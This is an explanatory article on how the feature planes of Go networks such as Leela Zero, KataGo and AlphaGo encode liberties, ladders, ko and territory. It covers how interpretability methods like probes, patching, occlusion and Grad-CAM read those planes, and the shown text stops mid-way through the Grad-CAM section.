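# What the Feature Planes of Go Networks Encode, and How Far They Can Be Read

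## What is a feature plane, and what must a Go network compute with it?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Since 2016 the strongest programs have relied on convolutional neural networks, which were first developed for images. The network receives a position as a stack of 19×19 grids, with one number per intersection. Each grid is called a feature plane, or channel, and each number in it is an activation. Designers decide what the input planes hold. For example, one plane might contain a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else. Each of the network's dozens of layers turns the stack it receives into a new one, and the last stack yields a choice of move and an estimate of who will win. Training determines what the planes in between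 hold, so anyone who wants to know why a network chooses one move over another has to work out what those planes contain.

Most of the evidence comes from two open-source programs, Leela Zero and KataGo. Leela Zero is a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. David Wu created KataGo and described its design in detail in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020).

### The rules of Go

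Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty intersections next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying the last of them. A group with one liberty left is in atari. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor define the game in ten short numbered rules that use a single relation. A point "reaches" a colour if a path of neighbouring points of its own colour leads to a point of that other colour. Stones that do not reach an empty point come off the board. The path can be of any length, which causes most of the difficulty for a network.

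In Tromp and Taylor's version of the rules, a player puts a stone on an empty point, removes any opposing stones without liberties, and then removes any of their own without liberties. The order matters because a stone played where it has no liberties survives if it captures something. If it captures nothing, the player's own stones come off, which is called suicide. Tromp and Taylor allow this, but most other rule sets forbid it. The only other restriction is that no move may recreate an earlier whole-board position. The most common case is ko, in which the two sides could otherwise keep retaking a single stone from each other forever, so the player who has just lost the stone has to play elsewhere first. Whether a ko capture is legal therefore depends on the previous moves as well as the stones now on the board.

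An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other is open. At the end, each player counts their own stones plus their territory, which is the empty points that reach only their colour. White moves second and typically gets 7.5 points of compensation, called komi.

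The ladder is a tactic that comes up often in work on Go networks. The attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it by one stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker removes that liberty with another atari from the other side. The chase runs in a staircase across the board until the defender reaches the edge and has nowhere to extend. If one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the fleeing group connects to it and escapes. Such a stone is called a ladder breaker, and it can determine whether a move fifteen lines away is good.

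### Planes, convolutions and residual blocks

A 3×3 convolution computes a new plane from a stack of old ones. At each intersection, it takes the 3×3 window centred there in every incoming plane, multiplies each number in the window by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum at the same intersection of the new plane. Points beyond the edge of the board count as zeros. The weights that produce one new plane make up a filter. The same filter runs over all 361 intersections, so it picks out the same pattern in a corner as in the centre. A function called the ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without it, a series of convolutions would amount to one large weighted sum, which cannot express a condition such as "count this only if a stone is here".

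Leela Zero has 18 input planes, so each filter in its first layer has 18 × 9 = 162 weights. In its largest version, each layer outputs 256 planes, which is 256 × 361 = 92,416 activations for a single position. Each filter after the first layer therefore has 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights.

Networks of this depth consist mostly of residual blocks. Each block passes its input through two 3×3 convolutions and adds the result to the input, so it only has to compute a correction to the stack. In KataGo, as Wu describes it, a rescaling step and a ReLU come before each convolution, and the addition comes last. Leela Zero applies another ReLU after the addition, so no negative numbers pass from one block to the next. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) gives 20 or 40 blocks of 256 planes as the standard for Go programs and reports that residual networks gained 600 Elo points, a gap at which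 the stronger side wins about 97% of games.

### Counting liberties with one filter

The liberties of a lone stone are the empty points among its four neighbours. If the stone belongs to the player to move, one filter on Leela Zero's input planes can count them.

Leela Zero has no input plane for empty points, but the filter can work them out. Two of the planes indicate the colour to move: one consists entirely of ones and the other of zeros, so together they add up to 1 everywhere on the board and to 0 beyond it. Subtract the plane of own stones and the plane of opposing stones, and what remains is 1 at empty points only. The filter therefore needs a weight of +1 on both colour planes and −1 on both stone planes at each of the four neighbours. Give it also a weight of +4 on own stones at the centre and a constant of −4. The other 145 weights are zero, and the output is

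(empty neighbours) + 4 × (own stone here) − 4.

| Intersection | Empty neighbours | Own stone here | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone stone in the open | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lone stone touching one enemy stone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone stone in a corner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty point, no stones nearby | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty point next to a stone | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The count is exact, and the ReLU wipes out everything that is not an own stone.

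Adding a second stone beside the first makes a pair at D4 and E4 with six liberties. The filter returns 3 at each stone, because each has three empty neighbours. No other choice of weights would help, because the window around D4 ends at column E and one of the liberties is at F4. A white stone on F4 would reduce the true count to five but change nothing in the window around D4, so the output there would stay the same.

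To get the right answer, the network must add up the counts along the group, and it can do that only one step at a time. Wu, in a later discussion of KataGo's weaknesses, compared 3×3 convolutions to "a game of telephone", in which each spot on the board passes something only to its neighbours. In his example, a stone with one liberty of its own has so far received a count of three from the east, so it passes four to the west. It has received one from the west, so it passes two to the east. In a row of three stones in the open, the end stones have three empty neighbours each and the middle stone has two. The first convolution finds these local counts. The second passes 3 from each end to the middle stone, which now has the correct total, 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The third passes 2 + 3 = 5 from the middle to each end, where adding the end stone's own 3 also gives 8.

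Summing the stones' local liberty counts can give the wrong total when a group bends. Three stones at D4, E4 and E5 have local counts of three, two and three, which sum to eight, but the group has only seven liberties because D5 touches two of the stones and is counted twice. A filter centred on the bend has all the relevant points in its window, so the correction takes little computation, but training still has to find this extra step. Wu was describing an algorithm that a network could plausibly learn, and did not find it by examining KataGo's weights.

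### How far a fact can travel

An activation's receptive field is the part of the board that can affect it. In Leela Zero, the first convolution extends this field by one point in each direction and each residual block extends it by two more, so after *n* blocks it reaches 1 + 2*n* points. Opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart. Eight blocks reach 17 points and nine reach 19, so information at one edge needs nine blocks to affect activations at the other. Opposite corners also need nine, because the 3×3 window includes the diagonals. A 40-block network then has 31 blocks left to use that information, and a 20-block network has 11.

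This arithmetic gives the earliest point at which information can arrive, though it may well arrive later. For liberties, the relevant distance is measured along the group, not in a straight line. If a snake of 40 stones is folded into one quarter of the board, its two ends may lie five lines apart, but under the telephone scheme a count must travel 39 steps from stone to stone to get from one end to the other. With the first convolution for the local counts, the total is 40 convolutions, or about twenty blocks.

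KataGo partly escapes the limit. Its first convolution is 5×5, which reaches two points away, so eight blocks are enough to cross the board. Wu also added global pooling to two or three of the blocks. The network takes the mean and maximum of some planes over the whole board and uses them to shift every number in the other planes up or down. A fact such as "there is a ko somewhere" can then affect all 361 points at once, though pooling does not transmit where the ko is.

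### From planes to a move

After the last block, two small sub-networks take the same stack of planes as input. The policy head gives a raw score, or logit, to each of the 361 intersections and to passing. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum turns the scores into probabilities, so a move whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The value head returns one number, which in Leela Zero ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The first AlphaGo used separate networks for the two jobs, and *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how they were merged into one. Because of the merger, a hidden plane may serve the choice of move, the estimate of the winner, or both.

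In play, a program does not simply take the most probable move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out variations one by one and at each position follows the move *c* with the highest value of

PUCT(*c*) = V(*c*) + 1.1 × P(*c*) × √(total playouts) / (1 + N(*c*)).

This is KataGo's version, in which V is the average result of the variations explored so far beyond the move, P is the probability from the policy head, and N is the number of playouts the move has had. Suppose that after 100 playouts a favourite has P = 0.40, N = 60 and V = 0.10, and an outsider has P = 0.03, N = 1 and V = 0. The favourite scores 0.172 and the outsider 0.165. If the next five playouts all go to the favourite and its average does not change, the outsider then scores higher and is explored next. The policy head thus guides the search, but the evaluations can outweigh its preferences. The textbook *Learning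 to Play* (2026) points out that the search uses the same network for both players throughout.

The network learns from games the program plays against itself. For each position, Leela Zero stores the input planes, the share of the search that each of the 362 moves received, and the game's eventual result as 1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy head predicts those shares and the value head predicts the result. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million such samples from 4.2 million games in 19 days. The policy head therefore learns to imitate the outcome of a look-ahead in a single pass, without playing out any variations, and the hidden planes must hold the information that makes this possible. Most studies of the hidden planes switch the search off and examine the network alone.

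### Looking like a concept, decoding it, using it

The claim that a hidden plane "represents liberties" can mean three different things, and we can distinguish them using only the liberty filter above.

Saying that a plane encodes a concept can mean that it looks like the concept when its activations are drawn on the board, with high numbers where a Go player would expect them. On ten boards with scattered single stones, the filter's output would look exactly like a liberty count. But on a board with a connected pair of stones, it would show 3 where the pair has 6 liberties. The strength of visual resemblance as evidence therefore depends on which positions an observer has tried, especially those chosen to test whether the proposed name is wrong.

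It can also mean that the concept can be decoded from a layer. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the concept from the layer's activations, then tests it on new positions. This works even when the information is spread over many planes and no single plane is recognizable. But a probe's success may have little to do with what the network has learned. With 17 well-chosen weights and a constant, a probe can count a lone stone's liberties directly from the input planes, before the network has had any training. A probe's score is therefore informative only when compared with the score the same probe gets on the raw input or on an untrained network.

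The strongest meaning is that the network uses the plane to choose its moves. Suppose every filter in the next convolution gives the liberty plane a weight of zero, and a later block overwrites the plane before it reaches the heads. The plane would still look right and a probe would still succeed, but the plane would not affect any move. Testing whether the network uses a plane therefore requires an intervention, such as activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two positions, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. By this test, a plane that looks like noise may matter a great deal. But if the two positions differ in more than their liberties, the copied activations may carry the other differences too, and the researcher cannot tell which one changed the output.

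## Which Go facts do designers write into the input planes?

We can tell what an input plane holds without probing or patching the network, because a programmer wrote the rule that fills it. Designers have disagreed about how much Go knowledge to include. A short routine can count a group's liberties exactly and give the network the result, or the network can receive only the stones and count liberties in its convolutions. Up to 2016, designers tended to add more computed facts. AlphaGo Zero dropped nearly all of them in 2017, and KataGo brought some back in 2019.

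### From seven planes to forty-eight

The early networks learned by predicting the moves of strong human players. Their designers judged an encoding largely by accuracy, the share of positions where the network's first choice matched the human's move. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, used seven planes. Three hold the stones of the player to move, sorted by whether their group has one, two, or at least three liberties. Three more do the same for the opponent, and the seventh marks a point where ko forbids a move. On a medium-sized network, sorting the stones by liberties raised accuracy from 35.7% to 36.8%. The ko plane added 0.2 percentage points, although a ko ban was in force for only 2.4% of the moves in their professional games.

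Clark and Storkey left out the previous moves on purpose. They worried that a network with this information would rely on a rule such as "play near the last move" and learn less about the position. They noted that an earlier network's accuracy had fallen from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves. They also expected such a rule to fail in real games, where the last move may be a bad one.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with 36 input planes. Five record how many turns ago a stone was played, and eight cover stone colour, liberties and legal points. Another 13 record how many stones a move at each point would capture and how many liberties the new group would have. The program has to try out each move to fill these 13 planes, so the network receives the results of a one-move look-ahead. One plane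 marks moves that capture stones in a ladder. Computing it takes a much deeper look-ahead, and it brought only a small benefit.

The last nine planes give the player's rank, because the training games came from amateurs of very different strengths. If a 5-dan player is to move, the fifth of these planes is all ones and the other eight are all zeros. After training, the researchers could set the rank themselves. Against a fixed opponent, the same network won 49% of its games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan.

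Facebook's program Darkforest used only 21 planes. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, kept the rank planes but removed everything that required trying out a move. They fitted the history into two planes by using fractions instead of ones and zeros. A stone that has been on the board for *t* turns gets the value *e* to the power of −0.1*t*, which is 0.37 after ten turns. An extended set of 25 planes also marked the border, the distance from the centre, and which player's stones were closer to each point, but it hardly improved accuracy. Darkforest predicted 57.1% of moves, against 55.2% for Maddison and colleagues, but its layers were also at least twice as wide, so the comparison does not prove that the look-ahead planes were useless.

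AlphaGo had the longest list of input features, with 48 planes for its policy network. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues also trained versions that received only the first 4, 12 or 20 planes. The table shows their results for networks with 192 filters per layer. The last two columns give the share of games each version won against the full 48-plane network, first with the networks choosing moves directly and then with AlphaGo's search.

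| Planes | What this step adds | Accuracy | Wins, no search | Wins, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Own stones, opposing stones, empty points; a plane of ones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | Turns since a stone was played (8) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | Liberties (8) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | Capture size (8), self-atari size (8), liberties after move (8), ladder capture, ladder escape, sensibleness, a plane of zeros | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

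Each set of eight planes encodes a whole number. A stone whose group has six liberties gets a 1 in the sixth liberty plane and a 0 in the other seven, and the eighth plane covers eight or more. The liberty planes therefore give the correct count at both D4 and E4, the connected pair that the single liberty filter in the previous section miscounted. Self-atari size is the number of the player's own stones that a move would expose to capture. A move is "sensible" if it is legal and does not fill one of the player's own eyes. The plane of zeros has no effect, because every weight on it multiplies a zero. AlphaGo's value network had a 49th plane indicating whether the current player was Black.

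The liberty planes did not improve accuracy, but without search they raised the share of wins from 30% to 38%. History improved accuracy much more and play less, as Clark and Storkey had suspected. With search, history brought the larger gain, 19 points compared with 6 for liberties, so it was more than a shortcut for guessing human moves. The paper's main text reports 57.0% accuracy with all planes and 55.7% with stones and history alone, but the network with all planes also had 256 filters per layer instead of 192. With the same number of filters, the 36 extra planes added 0.7 points.

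### AlphaGo Zero and the edge of the board

For AlphaGo Zero, which was meant to use no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, DeepMind cut the input to 17 planes, removing liberties, captures, ladders and legality. Eight planes show the current player's stones now and in the seven preceding positions, and eight show the opponent's. The last is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The network needs the earlier positions because the ban on repetition depends on them. It needs the colour plane because White receives komi and the other planes don't show which player is White. The program still could not play an illegal move, because its search considered only legal ones.

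The 17 planes have a small flaw because convolutions pad the board with zeros. Modern Descartes' *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets* (2016) explains that AlphaGo's plane of ones helps because its values change from 1 to 0 exactly at the edge. On this plane, a 3×3 filter with a weight of +8 at the centre and −1 on each of the eight neighbours gives 8 − 8 = 0 in the middle of the board, 8 − 5 = 3 on an edge and 8 − 3 = 5 in a corner.

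AlphaGo Zero has no permanent plane of ones, but when Black is to move, the colour plane is all ones and marks the edge of the board. When White is to move, the colour plane is 0 both on and off the board, so it does not mark the edge. The stone planes do not mark it either, because they are 0 both at empty points and off the board. On White's turn, the first convolution therefore cannot distinguish a lone stone in the corner, which has two liberties, from one in the centre, which has four.

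When White is to move, the network can't detect the edge of the board until the second convolution. Suppose a filter in the first convolution adds a positive constant, so that its output at empty points is, say, 0.5. The second convolution again assumes zeros beyond the board, so the drop from 0.5 to 0 reveals the edge. When Black is to move, the network has this information one convolution earlier, which resulted in a slight bias in Black's favour.

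Leela Zero adds an eighteenth plane so that the network can detect the board's edge equally well whichever color is to move. The source code, originally written by Pascutto, fills the seventeenth plane with ones if Black is to move and the eighteenth if White is, so one of the two always marks the full board. The other sixteen planes hold the same eight positions as AlphaGo Zero's.

Clark and Storkey had solved the same problem in 2014 with the opposite encoding, an extra plane with zeros on the board and ones beyond it. The plane left accuracy unchanged but slightly improved the average rank the network gave the expert's move, from 7.64 to 7.50. They also tried putting the ones in the opponent's plane, as if enemy stones surrounded the board, and got worse results.

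### KataGo brings some of the facts back

Wu's 2020 paper lists KataGo's input as 18 planes and ten single numbers. One plane marks the points that are on the board, which shows the network where the edge is and lets it play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. Two planes hold the stones. Three mark groups of either colour with exactly one, two or three liberties. One marks moves that are illegal because of ko or a wider ban on repetition, and five give the locations of the last five moves. Three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, in the current position and in the two before it, and another marks moves that catch an opposing group in a ladder. The last two show each player's "pass-alive" areas, which a known algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row.

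The ten numbers describe the whole game rather than particular points, so they do not need a grid. Five indicate which of the last five moves were passes. One is the komi divided by 15, positive for the player who receives it. Two encode the ko rule in force, one whether suicide is legal, and one whether komi and board size add up to an odd or even total. A separate layer turns the ten numbers into one constant for each output plane of the first convolution, and the network adds that constant at every point of the plane.

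Wu also trained a version without the Go-specific inputs for about two days. It finished 161 Elo points behind the full version, which had reached the weaker version's final strength with about two thirds of the training. The test removed liberties, ladders, pass-alive areas and the odd-or-even number together, along with two small rules that speed up the end of the game, so it does not measure how much each contributed.

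The table below sorts the planes of all seven encodings by what they hold. "Computed consequences" covers anything that requires the program to try out moves or prove a group safe.

| Encoding | Stones, empty points | Liberties | Ko, legality | Past moves | Computed consequences | Edge, colour, rank, constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey | (sorted by liberties) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
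| Maddison and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 36 |
| Darkforest, standard | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| AlphaGo, policy | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 26 | 2 | 48 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Leela Zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| KataGo | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 18, plus 10 numbers |

Leela Zero and KataGo both have 18 input planes, but six of KataGo's hold precomputed results that Leela Zero's network must learn to compute or do without.

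### One position in two encodings

Suppose a game begins with Black at E4, White at D16, Black at D5, White at R10, Black at F4 and White at E5. White's stone at E5 has two liberties, E6 and F5. If Black plays E6, White has to extend to F5, Black gives atari again from G5, and a ladder runs diagonally towards the upper right corner. No white stone is in its path, so Black eventually captures the whole chain.

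| Fact about the position | AlphaGo Zero's input | KataGo's input |
|---|---|---|
| Black stones at D5, E4, F4; White at E5, D16, R10 | Ones at those points in two planes | The same |
| Order of play | Earlier boards, back to the empty one | Locations of the last five moves |
| E5 has two liberties | Not given | A 1 at E5 in the two-liberty plane |
| Black's pair E4–F4 has five liberties | Not given | Not given, as the planes stop at three |
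| Black can capture E5 in a ladder | Not given | A 1 at E5 in the plane of capturable stones |
| The ladder starts at E6 | Not given | A 1 at E6 in the plane of capturing moves |
| Black gives White 7.5 points of komi | Ones throughout the colour plane | −0.5 |

If White's stone is at Q16 instead of R10, it lies on the ladder's path and acts as a ladder breaker, so E6 no longer captures anything. In AlphaGo Zero's input, this moves a single 1 on each of the three most recent boards and changes nothing near E5. The network has to connect the stone with a move in the opposite corner. Q16 is 11 columns from E6, so with 3×3 convolutions the information cannot arrive before the fifth residual block. In KataGo's input, the ones at E5 and E6 in the ladder planes also change to 0. The ladder routine has already followed the path to its end, so a filter in the first layer can detect the result.

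KataGo's input planes leave much for the network to compute. The liberty planes can provide enough information to settle the last moves of a capturing race, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, but they do not distinguish a group with five liberties from one with nine. The network has to compute that count through its convolutions, and a shallow network has few convolutions. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, a six-block version from April 2025 has too few layers to combine information from across the whole board and may be unusually weak in capturing races and with very large groups.

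### Setting komi to a fraction

How a network uses an input plane depends on its training. Leela Zero's two colour planes, for example, indicate whether the player to move is Black or White. Wu has pointed out that, because Leela Zero always trains with 7.5 points of komi, they equally indicate whether that player gives or receives komi.

If the planes really work as a komi setting, then values between 0 and 1 should stand for a smaller komi. Put *b* in the Black plane and 1 − *b* in the White plane. A network that interpolated in a straight line would behave as if the player to move received

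7.5 × (1 − 2*b*) points.

The player gives the full 7.5 points of komi when *b* = 1 and 4.5 points when *b* = 0.8, and there is no komi when *b* = 0.5. The two planes still add up to 1 everywhere on the board, so a filter can still use their sum to find the edge.

Training does not force the network to interpolate. Suppose one hidden plane computes *b* and another computes 2*b* − 1, with the ReLU setting negative results to zero. Both give 1 when Black is to move and 0 when White is, so they are identical in every training position. At *b* = 0.5, however, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. Over dozens of layers, such differences can affect the output unpredictably.

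People who tried fractional values got mixed results. Wu recalls that many Leela Zero networks gave fairly reasonable evaluations for reduced komi. The smaller networks tended to do well, while some of the later, larger ones produced complete nonsense. Wu guesses that a larger network has more freedom to fit the two trained settings without giving sensible evaluations in between. Wu is recalling other people's experiments and gives no figures, but the account shows that a plane's definition is not enough to predict how a network will respond to a new value in it. In *Experimental LeelaZero*, the forum user Uberdude reported one plausible result, in which a modified version running network 153 at zero komi gave Black a 60% chance of winning from the start. Uberdude does not describe how the modified version set the komi, so it may not have used fractional values.

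Later designers varied komi during training. KataGo randomizes komi in its training games, so its network learns from many values of the komi input. Metta, Parton and Pascutto (2018) handled komi in the output instead. Their network predicts two parameters of an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of winning at every possible komi. From these parameters they could estimate the score difference and how far the game was already decided. Some of their training games branched off from an uneven position with a new komi, so the training data included nonstandard values. They tested the method on 7×7 boards, and SAI, an offshoot of Leela Zero, now supports any komi.

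### Why ladder researchers chose Leela Zero

Researchers studying how a Go network recognizes ladders chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's input planes already mark ladders. They did so even though KataGo is stronger and was still in training, while Leela Zero's development had ended in 2021. In the position above, a probe would detect the ladder in KataGo's first layer, but it would detect it just as easily in an untrained network with the same input. If the researchers then added a ladder breaker at Q16 and KataGo stopped playing E6, they would learn only that the network uses its ladder planes.

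Blanking those planes would not solve the problem. Every working ladder in KataGo's training is marked with a 1 at the capturing move, so its output without that mark might be as meaningless as some Leela Zero networks' output for half a komi. Wu's version without Go-specific inputs would be a fairer subject, but it trained for only about two days. Leela Zero's fully trained networks receive only stones, past positions and the side to move, so anything their hidden planes contain about ladders must come from training.

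## What do hidden planes show when they are drawn on the board?

The most direct way to find out what a hidden plane encodes after training is to draw it. A researcher runs the network on a position and colours each of the board's 361 intersections according to the plane's activation there. Wu did this in 2017 and 2018 with GoNN, a series of experiments that later led to KataGo. The GoNN networks whose planes Wu drew were trained only to predict the next move in games between strong human players.

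### Sixteen planes in GoNN's policy head

Wu had added a side branch to the policy head so that conditions anywhere on the board could affect the choice of a local move. It works in four steps:

1. A 3×3 convolution computes 16 extra planes.
2. The network reduces each of these planes to its mean and its maximum over the whole board, which gives 32 numbers. The first version also used the standard deviation, but this turned out not to help.
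3. A matrix of trained weights turns these numbers into one number for each plane in the main part of the policy head.
4. The network adds that number to the plane at every intersection.

Such a branch is useful in a ko. Before retaking a ko, a player ideally makes a ko threat, a move elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, which may be on the other side of the board. Suppose that one of the 16 planes has a 5 at the ko and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 0.014, but its maximum is 5, so the network can detect the ko from the maximum. Suppose also that a plane in the main part of the policy head has −1 wherever a move would make a good ko threat and −4 at all other points. Without a ko, the ReLU sets the whole plane to zero. With a ko, the branch adds 3 at every intersection, which raises the threats to 2 and the other points to −1, so only the threats remain after the ReLU.

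Wu drew the 16 planes in various positions and was surprised that nearly all of them made sense to a Go player.

| Planes | Where the activations are high | What Wu thought the network used them for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Near any stone; within a wide radius of any stone; away from strong or settled groups; along unfinished borders between territories | Telling the opening, middle game and endgame apart |
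| 5 | Near the last move or the one before it, in five different ways | Unknown |
| 1 | At any ko fight that is worth something | Deciding whether to play a ko threat |
| 4 | Near weak groups, in contact fights and in other urgent areas | Deciding whether to play elsewhere |
| 2 | In areas the player to move controls; in areas the opponent controls | Deciding whether to play safely or take risks |

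The mean of a plane such as "within a wide radius of any stone" tracks how far the game has progressed. If the plane has a 1 at every point within five lines of a stone, a first stone at D4 covers 81 points and the mean is 0.22. Once there is a stone at the corresponding point in each of the other corners, the mean is 0.90 and can hardly rise further. The plane therefore separates the first few moves from the rest of the game, which is how Wu interpreted it.

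The five planes that are active near recent moves are harder to explain. Wu could see where their activations were high, and that the five differed, but not why their means and maxima were useful to the network. Pooling discards location, so a plane with the same patch of high values around every last move would have nearly the same mean and maximum on every turn. These planes can only be useful if the size of the patch or the values in it depend on something else, perhaps on whether the last move needs an answer.

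Another of Wu's experiments fits this guess. Wu left out the move history in 5–10% of training positions so that the network could also play without it. In one position, the network unnecessarily answered a slow move in the lower left. When Wu blanked the history, the network favored more urgent areas at the top. The last move evidently influenced where the network played, but the experiment does not show that this influence came through these five planes.

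### Does the network use the ko plane?

Wu published a drawing of the ko plane in a position where a player had just taken a ko. The activations were highest at the ko, with weak checkerboard-like patterns elsewhere. The network suggested a distant ko threat in this position, but did not suggest such moves in a position without a ko.

Pooling can explain how the information travelled so far. In a five-block GoNN network with ordinary convolutions, the first convolution carries information two points, the blocks carry it another ten and the policy head three more, for a total of 15. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so without pooling a ko at one edge could not affect a move at the other.

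But the comparison doesn't isolate the ko plane. A player who takes a ko also makes the last move there, so the five planes near recent moves and the planes for urgent areas may also change. A researcher could test the ko plane alone with activation patching, replacing only that plane's mean and maximum with their values from a position without a ko.

Wu also trained a network without the branch and compared the losses. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move the human played. A network that always gave the human's move a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.386 nats, and GoNN's 12-block network reached 1.378 on games between strong amateurs. Removing the branch raised the loss by about 0.04 nats over the first several million training steps, so the probabilities given to the human moves were about 4% lower on average.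 Such gaps usually shrink with more training, but Wu guessed that at least 0.01 nats would remain.

Later GoNN networks had pooling in some residual blocks as well. With 400 playouts per move, one of them was 77 to 79 Elo points ahead of two networks without any pooling. With 100 playouts, the lead was 53 to 72 points. This is only modest evidence, because two networks that Wu trained identically once finished 74 points apart.

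These results support the pooling structure as a whole, but they do not confirm any of the labels. Removing the branch might raise the loss by 0.04 nats even if Wu had misread half the planes. Wu saw something similar with a block designed for reading ladders. It lowered the loss, but the network did not learn to read ladders with it, and Wu never found out what the network used it for.

### Territory in a network that only predicts moves

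The two planes for controlled areas are the most surprising, because nothing in the training data indicated who won or which points each side ended up with. One of Wu's drawings shows a rough map of territory in which a white group in the upper right is marked as dead, meaning that White can no longer save it. A plane that only measured closeness to white stones would have assigned that area to White, so the drawing rules out the simplest alternative label.

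Estimating territory helps a network predict moves. As Wu notes in the KataGo paper, strong players tend to choose simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind. Predicting their moves therefore requires an estimate of who is ahead, and the means of these two planes can give a rough one. If the means are 0.49 and 0.47, and each plane has a 1 at the points one player controls, the difference is 0.02 × 361, or about seven points. Players also rarely move inside settled territory, so a map of it helps the network rule out moves.

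Wu returned to these drawings in a comment on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, a study of Leela Zero's hidden planes. Wu argued that predicting moves is enough to produce the internal feature needed for a basic estimate of the winner, and that AlphaGo Zero's large gain from using one network for both tasks is therefore less surprising. GoNN is better evidence for this than KataGo would be, because Wu trained KataGo to predict the final owner of every point, and a territory plane in KataGo might exist only because of that training.

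One drawing cannot show how closely the plane follows territory. The plane might represent the expected owner of each point at the end of the game, or only how strong the surrounding stones are now. These usually agree, and the drawing of the dead group fits both. To tell which one the plane represents, a researcher would have to compare it with the final ownership in many games, especially games in which a strong-looking group later died.

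### Why these planes may be unusually readable

Wu labelled all 16 planes in the branch, not just the clearest ones. But each layer in the main part of these networks has 192 planes, and there are good reasons to expect those to be less readable.

The branch reduces each of its planes to a couple of numbers. If one plane combined ko fights with territory, its mean would add the two together, and no later layer could separate them from that number. Training therefore favours planes that hold one fact each. An ordinary convolution receives all 192 planes at every intersection and can separate facts that are mixed across several of them, so there is less need for each plane to hold only one fact.

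GoNN also provides some evidence that pooled planes differ from the others. For a time, Wu replaced the ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by a trained factor *a* instead of setting them to zero. In the pooled planes, *a* averaged 0.30, so negative numbers stayed negative. In the other layers, its average was between about −0.15 and −0.40, which made negative numbers positive. With *a* = −0.3, inputs of −10 and 3 both become 3. A drawing of such a plane would use the same colour for points that match the filter's pattern and points that strongly contradict it. Wu could not explain why training produced these values. Leela Zero and KataGo use the ordinary ReLU, so their planes do not have this ambiguity.

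The labels also depend on one expert's judgement of a limited number of positions, and the published drawings are selected examples. Others could test the label "any ko fight that is worth something" by comparing the plane's activations in two positions with the same ko shape, one with a large group at stake and one with a single stone. If the activations were equally high, the plane would be detecting the shape rather than the value of the fight.

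### Hiding parts of the board

Drawing planes one at a time is slow when every layer has hundreds of them. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* distinguishes between looking for the meaning of individual neurons, as Wu did with planes, and measuring how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The second approach produces a heat map of the board without anyone having to label a plane.

Pang and Ito (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, drew the intermediate layers of a network that predicts moves, partly to see what happens during training. They also hid parts of the board to find out which parts mattered for the next move. Their 2021 journal article with the same title added Grad-CAM heat maps, laid over the board to explain the network's choices. These techniques all come from image recognition, and some are poorly suited to Go.

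Hiding parts of the input is called occlusion. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, describes the score of each part as the output for the original image minus the output with that part hidden. In the ladder from the previous section, a white stone at Q16 protects White's stone at E5. Suppose the network gives Black's move at E6 a probability of 0.05, which rises to 0.60 when a researcher removes Q16. The score of Q16 for that move is −0.55, and a map of the scores correctly shows the stone as important. Mapping every point separately takes up to 361 additional runs of the network.

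A grey patch can hide part of a photograph, but a Go board has no equivalent, because a point without a stone is an empty point, which has its own meaning. Removing a stone gives its neighbours a new liberty and may bring a dead group back to life. It may also create a position that would never occur in a game, and the network's response to that position may have little to do with how it handled the original.

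Removing stones also cannot show that empty points matter. A working ladder depends on an empty path, but the path has no stones to remove, so the map leaves it blank. The method can also miss stones that matter. If White has a second ladder breaker at K10, removing either one leaves the ladder broken, so both score near zero, although White's escape depends on having at least one of them.

### Grad-CAM

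*Grad-CAM* (2017) introduced a faster method that uses derivatives. A derivative measures how quickly an output changes when one number inside the network increases slightly. For a chosen move, the method takes the derivative of its logit with respect to every activation in the final convolutional layer and averages the results for each plane:

weight of plane *k* = mean over the board of ∂(logit) / ∂(activation of plane *k*)

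It then adds up the planes at each intersection, multiplied by these weights, and sets negative sums to zero:

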